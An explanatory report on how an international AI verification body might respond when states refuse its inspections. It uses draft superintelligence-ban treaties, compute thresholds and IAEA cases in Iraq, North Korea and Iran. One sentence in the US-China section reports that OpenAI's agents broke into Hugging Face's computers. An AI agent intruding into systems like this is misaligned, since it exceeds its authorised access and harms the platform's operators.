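# When states refuse the requests of an international AI verification body

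## What would an AI verification body ask states to do?

An AI verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states comply with a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Its closest precedents are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. As of December 2026, no AI verification body exists. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create one, and in September 2026 a group of national leaders asked members of the United Nations (UN) to explore the idea.

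Suppose the body exists and its treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to build an AI model. A member state gives the body satellite images of a windowless building with its own electrical substation, and the body's council votes to inspect it. Inspectors arrive and ask to enter what they believe is an undeclared data centre, a building full of networked computers. The government refuses, saying the site is military. The inspectors have no police force and no warrant that a local court would enforce. They can leave and report the refusal, but what happens next depends on other governments.

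### Two draft agreements

Two texts by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describe such a body in enough detail to work through this case. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. An International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would verify the ban. The drafters write that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well, and they call their numbers guesses.

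*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes pursuing the same end through a coalition led by the United States and China. At first only those two states would sit on the executive council, which makes the decisions, because an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties have to consent. The choice also reflects who could break a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would probably need a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

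Both texts come from people who think AI on its present course could well kill everyone, and the halt they want might last for decades. A treaty with a milder aim, such as safety tests before release, would require less of states, but it would still need declarations and some form of access.

### Why the rules would apply to chips

Developers build an AI model by training it: computers run the model on large amounts of data and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the results improve. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Researchers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations that the computers carry out. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total for a run follows from four numbers:

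total FLOP = chips × rated operations per second per chip × share of the rated speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would take about 23 days to perform 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), and ten thousand would take a little over two days.

The two MIRI drafts share the same two compute thresholds. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the body, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and are monitored, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned. The If Anyone Builds It draft adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model. It also counts operations both as 16-bit equivalents and as the chips perform them, and uses the higher number, so a developer gains nothing by changing the number format.

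These are low limits. Scher and colleagues cite figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the upper threshold would have ruled out training models that people were already using in 2025. People could keep using those models, because the ban covers only new training. Scher and colleagues defend the low limits because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, and setting the line too high could do enormous harm.

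Chips are easier to track than FLOP, which nobody can count from outside a building, or code, which can be e-mailed across borders. They are expensive and specialised, a frontier run needs thousands of them, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. Both drafts therefore require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold and four years to reach the 10^24 threshold. Owners of smaller clusters can stay outside the inspection system because they could hardly break the ban in any useful time.

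The fit would not last by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year as developers found better methods. If that continued, in slightly more than four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce what 10^24 produces today. For this reason, both drafts also restrict research into better training methods, and the thresholds can change after the treaty is in force. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the head of the agency change them immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. A government that agreed to one limit could therefore later face a stricter one. Scher and colleagues also admit that control over chips will not stop some other way of building AI if it needs far fewer chips.

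### Four kinds of request

A request here is a formal demand by the verification body. The MIRI drafts contain dozens of requests, of four kinds. The terms in the table come from the treaty draft.

| Request | Who must comply | Terms in the If Anyone Builds It draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare chips and training runs | Every member | A register of all clusters above 16 H100s within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days; 14 days' notice before chips move; a report before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP |
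| Admit inspectors | The member under inspection | Continuous checks at declared sites; entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year per country |
| Halt or change a run | The member where the run takes place | A pause on the agency's order; power off for chips whose use the agency cannot verify |
| Act against another state | All other members | No chip sales to outsiders without permission; intelligence; sanctions; sabotage or military attack as a last resort |

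Declarations come first because inspectors need something to check against. The register lists the chips' locations, number, serial numbers and connections to one another. A broken chip counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction, since a state could otherwise declare working chips broken and keep using them. Before a training run between the thresholds, the agency receives all the training code and may look at the data under supervision. Companies guard this material closely, so governments have a commercial reason to hold back even at the declaration stage. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run counts as approved. But the If Anyone Builds It draft lets the agency extend that period as often as it likes, and the state can only appeal to the agency's head or the executive council.

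Inspectors routinely visit declared sites, aided by cameras and instruments. They can also make a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where someone suspects a violation, like the windowless building above. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a member or the agency's own analysts present evidence, and a majority of the executive council must approve the visit. The state then has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must accept the team's members. A government can therefore obstruct an inspection before the team tries to enter, either by objecting to its members or by keeping officials away from the perimeter, which is also on its territory.

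An order to halt is harder to obey than a request for access, because the state gives up the thing it wants. The agency may pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring finds worrying capabilities, and the pause lasts until the agency considers it safe to continue. It may also slow the connections between chips so that they can run existing models but cannot easily train new ones. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft's dispute procedure, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A training run on ten thousand H100s could pass the upper threshold before the explanation is due. Members can ask for a challenge inspection instead, but that takes time too, because it requires a vote and a day's notice.

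The remaining requests go to states that have done nothing wrong. Members must generally refuse to supply chips to countries outside the treaty. They must also check on one another using their national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. The draft only encourages them to use these means to check on countries outside the treaty. The executive council can also call for sanctions against a violator. Scher and colleagues describe a similar series of escalating measures, which starts with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions and ends with disrupting another country's AI project.

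### Refusal by the inspected state and by everyone else

Declarations, inspections and halts depend on the cooperation of the state under suspicion, while embargoes, shared intelligence and sanctions depend on the other members. Either can refuse, but their refusals look quite different.

When an inspected state refuses a request, there is usually an event that a report can describe, such as a missed deadline or a gate that stayed shut. The reason for the refusal is less clear. The building may hold an illegal training run, or it may hold a missile programme that has nothing to do with AI. The If Anyone Builds It draft does not presume guilt when a state refuses access. It presumes guilt only for AI development that exceeds the limits without the agency's permission, which it treats as an attempt to build superintelligence.

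A state may never have to announce that it won't act against a violator. Its companies may keep selling the violator chips, its intelligence service may withhold satellite images, or its delegate may abstain. This kind of refusal probably matters more than the inspected government's own, because that government will weigh the consequences of keeping inspectors out, and those consequences depend on what other states do. The same country can also refuse in two roles, for instance by voting against an inspection of its ally and then supplying the ally with chips. A joint refusal occurs when several states refuse the body's requests by agreement, or because each expects the others to refuse.

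### Why the body's organs cannot compel anyone

The ISIA in the If Anyone Builds It draft has three organs, as treaty organisations of this type usually do. A conference of all members meets at least once a year, adopts the budget and elects most of the executive council. The council, which is the equivalent of the IAEA's Board of Governors, has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom). It approves challenge inspections and decides whether a state has broken the treaty, and its voting rules determine how few states can block either decision. The secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, under a director-general whom the council appoints and can recall.

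None of the three has soldiers, police or territory, and their money comes from their members. The inspected state controls the visas, airport, road and electricity supply. The treaty legally obliges that state to let inspectors in, but no court has officers who could enforce a judgment against it.

The council also depends on states after it finds a violation. It can require the violating state to accept more monitoring and give up AI hardware, but both measures need that state's cooperation. It can also call for sanctions and recommend what the If Anyone Builds It draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes, but other governments would have to carry these out. A state willing to use force doesn't need the council's permission beforehand, since the council reviews the action afterwards.

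Referring the case to a higher political body does not solve the problem. The draft treaty lists an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps before force, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto action there. A state can also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. It must help inspectors remove or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves, but a government that is leaving because it wants those chips seems unlikely to help.

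### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has proposed a body with powers like these. The closest official text is a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026. It then had 22 signatures, from leaders or ministers of 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and from the president of the European Commission. None of the five states with a permanent seat on the ISIA's council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) had signed by that date. The appeal remains open to other leaders, so more may have signed since.

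The signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability levels. Of the four kinds of request, this covers declarations and perhaps access. The text has nothing about orders to halt a run or sanctions against a state that refuses.

The United States and China have dealt with each other directly instead. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, or "super intelligence", as the Trump administration calls it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two presidents also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the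 American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had done something similar to the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in the year. Triolo added that both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report such incidents.

A notice through this channel would resemble a declaration, except that no third party checks it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the arrangement as a voluntary, non-binding confidence-building measure with no mechanism for verification or enforcement. Before the next summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety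 talks*.

That summit took place in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, and accounts of it do not quite match. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them. The press appears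 to have reported no such details by 4 December. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding on military AI.

Trump used the same trip to declare his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. His administration has asked American developers for a voluntary accord. On 3 December, officials and six companies agreed on dates for it, including the end of 2026 for each company to hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies choose these auditors themselves, and the plan includes no foreign inspectors.

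Researchers have taken the subject a little further. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out ways the two countries could turn shared safety commitments into claims each could check. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

Any future embargo on chips would also need the cooperation of the countries that supply the industry, many of which have begun to sort themselves into groups. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes two. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories, including Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment, and South Korea, which dominates advanced memory. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, has 37 members, including Russia,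 Brazil and Indonesia. Membership commits states to less than the phrase "Silicon Curtain" suggests, since Pax Silica is non-binding and Kazakhstan, which also signed the September appeal, belongs to both groups.

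## What happens when a single state refuses inspectors?

The IAEA has the longest experience of states that refuse inspectors, though most of its work goes smoothly. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field and reached conclusions about 179 states. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (Anews, 2026) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi gave these figures to the UN Security Council in October 2026. He was there because Iran had kept his inspectors out of nearly all its nuclear sites. Iraq and North Korea had refused inspectors before. The agency followed roughly the same procedure in all three cases, but the results were very different.

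### The IAEA's procedure

The procedure comes from the IAEA's founding treaty, called the Statute, which deals with violations in Article XII.C, and from the standard agreement on safeguards, the agency's word for its checks on nuclear material. The standard agreement is a model text from the early 1970s. Each state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) signs its own copy with few changes.

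| Step | Who must act | If they do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information or access | The inspected state | The secretariat asks again and reports the problem to the Board of Governors |
| Special inspection | The Director General, who asks for it, and the state, which must agree to the extra access | The Board can demand access, but inspectors cannot force their way in |
| Finding of non-compliance | A majority of the Board members voting for or against | The secretariat keeps reporting, and the state has no formal violation to answer |
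| Referral | The Board again | The case stays with the agency |
| Security Council decision | Nine of its 15 members, with none of the five permanent members against | No new UN sanctions and no binding order to comply |
| Action by individual states | Any government willing to bear the cost | The refusal costs the state little beyond its reputation |

On a routine inspection, inspectors visit agreed points within declared places. A special inspection can go further, and the agency may ask for one when information from the state "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". It must then consult the state, and it may enter additional places only "in agreement with the State". If the two sides disagree, they can go to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Under paragraph 18 of the agreement, the Board can bypass the tribunal by deciding that access is "essential and urgent", which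 obliges the state to act without delay.

An IAEA special inspection gives a state far more warning than the 24 hours of a challenge inspection in the If Anyone Builds It draft. The IAEA has hardly ever used this power. Romania's new government invited a special inspection in 1992 to expose what its communist predecessor had done, and North Korea refused one the next year. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign a voluntary Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at a day's notice or less. Iran applied it under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers and stopped in 2021.

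Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute requires a response to non-compliance but doesn't define the term or set a deadline. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board "shall" call on the state to correct the violation and "shall" report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board has sometimes found a violation at one meeting and voted on the referral many months later.

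Paragraph 19 of the standard agreement also allows the Board to refer a state when the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. Nobody has to prove misuse, so a government cannot escape referral simply by keeping inspectors out. However, the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and members who want to wait can always argue that the state deserves another chance.

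The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the agency can suspend a state's membership rights. A government with its own nuclear industry can tolerate these penalties. Only the Security Council can impose embargoes that bind every country, and governments must still enforce them through their own customs officers and banks.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

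Inspectors have never had stronger backing than in Iraq. Before 1991 the IAEA had regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, but it had missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium, a process that can produce material for a bomb. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. The IAEA handled nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. A trade embargo would stay in force until Iraq complied, so the Council had in effect decided how to respond to a refusal before the first one happened.

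Iraq refused anyway, and on 28 June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah. This time the consequences came quickly. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme on 7 July, the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 18 July, and the UN Security Council demanded unconditional access in Resolution 707 on 15 August. In September, Iraqi forces trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not give up documents about the bomb programme, but the team left with them. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material.

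The inspectors' position weakened as the Council divided. By 1998 Russia, France and China wanted to ease the pressure on Iraq, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep it up. Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998. The inspectors left in mid-December, just before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing without a new Council vote. When the Council created a successor to UNSCOM a year later, Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained. Iraq would not admit the new inspectors, and UN weapons inspectors stayed out of the country for almost four years in all.

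Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, while an American invasion force was gathering in the region. Earlier that month, the UN Security Council had voted 15–0 for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. Hans Blix, who led the new inspectors, credited the military build-up with Iraq's change of mind. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain could not win Council backing for war, withdrew their draft resolution on 17 March and invaded within days.

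Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, confirmed ElBaradei's finding in 2004, when he reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq's cooperation had been incomplete, but it had opened its sites, and it was invaded even though the inspectors had found no nuclear programme. Governments that later considered admitting inspectors could conclude that doing so might not protect them from invasion.

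### North Korea, 1993

North Korea refused inspectors who had no Council mandate. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, another bomb material, once. IAEA chemists analysed samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work.

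Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, formally asked for a special inspection on 9 February 1993. On 25 February the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent" and gave North Korea a month. On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. Withdrawal takes three months and would have ended the safeguards agreement, and with it the inspectors' right to be there.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and referred it to the Security Council in the same decision, by 28 votes to 2 (China and Libya) with 4 abstentions. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution urged North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions. Both sides knew a Chinese veto would stop anything harsher.

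Direct talks with the United States achieved more. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. The crisis returned in 1994, when North Korea removed spent fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. The IAEA Board cut off most technical assistance in June, and North Korea left the agency within days. That October, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, agreeing to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal postponed full disclosure of past production until much of the work on those reactors was complete.

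The special inspection never took place. The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, until the deal collapsed in late 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The agency had correctly detected a false declaration, but the only deal that brought inspectors back required the agency to stop pressing for the inspection that could have settled the matter.

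### Iran, 2025–26

Iran's latest refusal grew out of an older investigation. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and since 2019 Iran had failed to give "technically credible answers" about them, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that this amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

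Grossi described the events in a report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The IAEA halted its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi responded that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September 2025, he and Iran's foreign minister signed a deal in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities.

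The Cairo deal partly worked. Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had returned and visited many of the facilities that the attacks had spared (IAEA, 2025). They did not get into the bombed plants at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding fuller information and access, and Iran declared the Cairo deal over within hours. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. The UN's political chief told the Security Council that a UN report of 19 June recorded no field verification in Iran under the safeguards agreement (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*).

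The Board voted on Iran four times during these months.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must account for its uranium and give access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Information and access are "essential and urgent"; no referral yet | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

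Russia and China voted against all four resolutions. Burkina Faso also voted against the first, and Niger against the other three. The Board's membership changes once a year, after the agency's General Conference in September, so the same 35 states sat on it for the last three votes. Only 34 of them voted each time, and in June and September 2026 the missing member could not vote because it was behind on its payments to the agency. Between November 2025 and September 2026, support grew by four votes, abstentions fell by four, and no opponent changed sides.

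In June 2026 the Board used the language of paragraph 18, the same power it had used against North Korea, and warned that it was "ready to take further action". In his report of 1 September, Grossi described Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral rested mainly on the old investigation into uranium traces, as Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) explained, although the inspectors' loss of access had become the more urgent problem.

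### The Security Council after the referral

After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. The prospects were worse this time. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told AFP on the day of the vote that the referral was "an exercise in futility", Gulf News reported.

The Council met the day after the referral. Russia's ambassador said Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September the United States proposed extending the mandate of a panel of experts that would monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Those sanctions had returned in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. The draft received 11 votes, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.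 Russia and China vetoed it, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The General Assembly met on 1 October to discuss the veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but the Assembly cannot overturn vetoes.

The Council took up the referral on 27 October. Western members and Bahrain had requested the meeting, and Russia and China tried to block it, according to Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026). The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the meeting went ahead after a vote of 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The Council had split the same way over holding a meeting in March, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, and another in July. The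 eleven members can therefore have the Council discuss Iran as often as they like. Grossi spoke at the October meeting, but the Council does not appear to have adopted any measure in response to the referral by early December.

### Iran's case for refusing

Iran denies that it is refusing inspectors. On the day of the referral, its ambassador told the Board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which let a state suspend a treaty obligation if events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances in which the state accepted it. He added that the agency had stopped inspecting first, when it withdrew its staff.

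This argument has some merit, since no inspector could have worked safely at Fordow during an air raid. But Grossi told the Security Council in October that his inspectors had been ready to return for many months. He also said Iran was withholding access to all facilities, damaged or undamaged, except the Bushehr power plant. Bushehr is under the same threat of attack, yet Iran arranged visits there. Iran seems to be choosing where to allow inspectors, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that access is impossible.

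Najafi also argued that Article XII.C requires credible evidence of a breach, and that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. The article sets no such standard. Under paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement, the agency may refer a state if it cannot verify that no material has been diverted. Otherwise a state could refuse inspections and then cite the lack of evidence in its defence.

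By November 2026, Najafi's arguments relied more on security. Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran, reported in *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* that he told the Board Iran would judge each inspection request case by case and reconsider which inspectors to admit. He said Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations but had not used it. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes him as saying Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while handing over details of its sites.

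He then asked what use information from bombed facilities could have except to prepare new strikes. He pointed out that the United States was offering rewards of several million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear programme and scientists. Tabnak's *ایران اطلاعات حساس خود را در اختیار دیگران قرار نمیدهد* (2026) has the fullest account of this part of his speech.

Grossi does not appear to have answered that question directly. His closest reply came a year earlier, after Iran accused the agency of helping Israel and the United States to attack. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports that he "vigorously" rejected the charge and said nobody could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action. That reply does not address Najafi's later point, which was about whether inspectors' findings could help someone choose targets. In the November 2026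 report, Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The targeting argument is stronger than the legal one. In its November 2025 resolution, the Board asked Grossi to report where Iran keeps its enriched uranium, how much it has and in what chemical form. The United States, which had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites five months before, sits on the Board and would receive his report. These reports are nominally confidential, but Reuters obtained the November 2026 one on the day the agency issued it. There was also a precedent in Iraq. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's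 knowledge.

Still, the argument does not cover everything Iran withholds. The world has known for years where Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan are, so a visit would reveal little about their location. The sensitive fact is whether the uranium is still there and, if not, where Iran has taken it. The agency could perhaps verify the quantity and keep the location from the Board, but the members who voted for the resolution asked for the location. An AI verification body would face the same objection, because its register would show where every large group of chips is, and the If Anyone Builds It draft allows military attack as a last resort.

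### What inspectors could know without access

After a refusal, inspectors have only old samples, satellite images and whatever governments choose to tell them. This was enough to show that North Korea's nuclear declaration was false, but the International Atomic Energy Agency could not work out how much plutonium the country had.

The agency knows what Iran had before the bombing but very little about what remains. The largest concern is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent level used in weapons. Grossi has said this could make as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Satellite images have shown vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stores such material. Inspectors still cannot tell whether there is uranium in the enrichment plant that diplomats believe lies in those tunnels, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium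 stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. The bombing began that day, so no inspector has ever seen the plant, and the agency has not confirmed its exact location.

In October 2026 Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Construction is visible from above, unlike a few hundred kilograms of uranium in a tunnel. This is why Grossi reported in November that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the uranium, although he had no evidence that it had.

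Without inspectors, governments can be dangerously wrong about what a state is doing. Inspectors were absent from Iraq between 1998 and 2002, and American intelligence agencies wrongly came to believe that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. North Korea kept inspectors away from evidence of a real nuclear programme. The two refusals looked much alike from outside, so a government deciding whether to punish a refusal has to guess whether the state is hiding a real programme.

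### How long each step took

| Case | First step to finding of non-compliance | Finding to referral | Referral to first Council resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, 1991 | 20 days from the warning shots | Same day | 28 days |
| North Korea, 1993 | 51 days from the request for a special inspection | Same day | 40 days |
| Iran, 2025–26 | About six years from the first unanswered questions | 454 days, or 15 months | None in the first 12 weeks |

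Iran's 15 months run almost exactly from the day inspectors lost access, because the bombing began the morning after the finding. The procedure accounts for only part of the delay. Two wars and several rounds of talks fell within this period, and Western governments were holding the referral back as a threat. A senior Western diplomat said in June 2026 that the Board's resolution was meant to "keep diplomatic pressure on Iran", according to Ynetnews. Holding back the referral was probably sensible when everyone expected Russia and China to block Council action, since a referral that led nowhere would no longer work as a threat.

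Even the Iraqi timetable would be too slow for some AI violations. A country needs months or years to build a nuclear bomb, but a large cluster could pass the upper compute threshold and finish a training run within days, before a council had met. An AI body with this procedure could punish a short run afterwards, but it would have to rely on monitors already inside the data centre to stop it.

### What changed the state's behaviour

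Referral alone persuaded none of these governments to readmit inspectors. Iraq complied under an existing embargo and the threat of force, then stopped cooperating once the Council's members disagreed about how long to maintain the pressure. It reopened its sites in 2002 only because an invasion looked likely. North Korea accepted inspectors at its frozen reactor because the United States offered it fuel and power stations. These examples may make the procedure look weaker than it is, because they all became crises, and cases where a state complied after a private warning rarely make the news.

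Force had the opposite effect in Iran, where the strikes of June 2025 nearly ended regular inspections. Each side blames the other for what followed. Iran restored some access after negotiating the Cairo deal with the agency, then cancelled the deal on the day of a hostile vote. The timing suggests that Iran treats access as something to trade, but it does not prove that the vote caused the cancellation, because UN sanctions had already returned in September.

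President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. Two months later, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi set two conditions for access to the damaged sites that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cannot grant: a permanent end to the war and the fulfilment of Iran's demands, including demands on the United States.

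## Why would states refuse together?

Iran decided by itself to keep inspectors out, and Russia and China then shielded it in the Security Council. In a joint refusal, several governments would turn the same body away. That would be unusual, because states keep most of their treaty promises. The political scientist Beth Simmons noted in a 1998 review that even some leading realists, who think states follow power rather than law, accept that compliance is fairly widespread.

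Governments have several reasons to comply. A government may keep to a limit on training runs because its rivals do too and would stop if it did. It may want a reputation for honouring agreements, which it will need when it negotiates the next one. It may value the benefits of membership, such as technical help or the right to buy chips, or fear penalties.

Political scientists often describe the first of these reasons, reciprocity, with a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Xinyuan Dai observes that this model has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. Suppose two rivals have agreed to limit their training runs. In any year, each gains by exceeding the limit, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both exceed it than if both comply. If the game goes on for many years, each can respond to a violation by exceeding the limit itself the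 next year, and that prospect can lead both to comply. Neither can respond to a violation it doesn't know about, so in this theory, inspectors matter mainly for the information they provide.

Each of these reasons to comply weakens when other states also refuse. A state then sees less restraint from others to reciprocate, loses less reputation by refusing, gains less from membership, and faces penalties from fewer governments.

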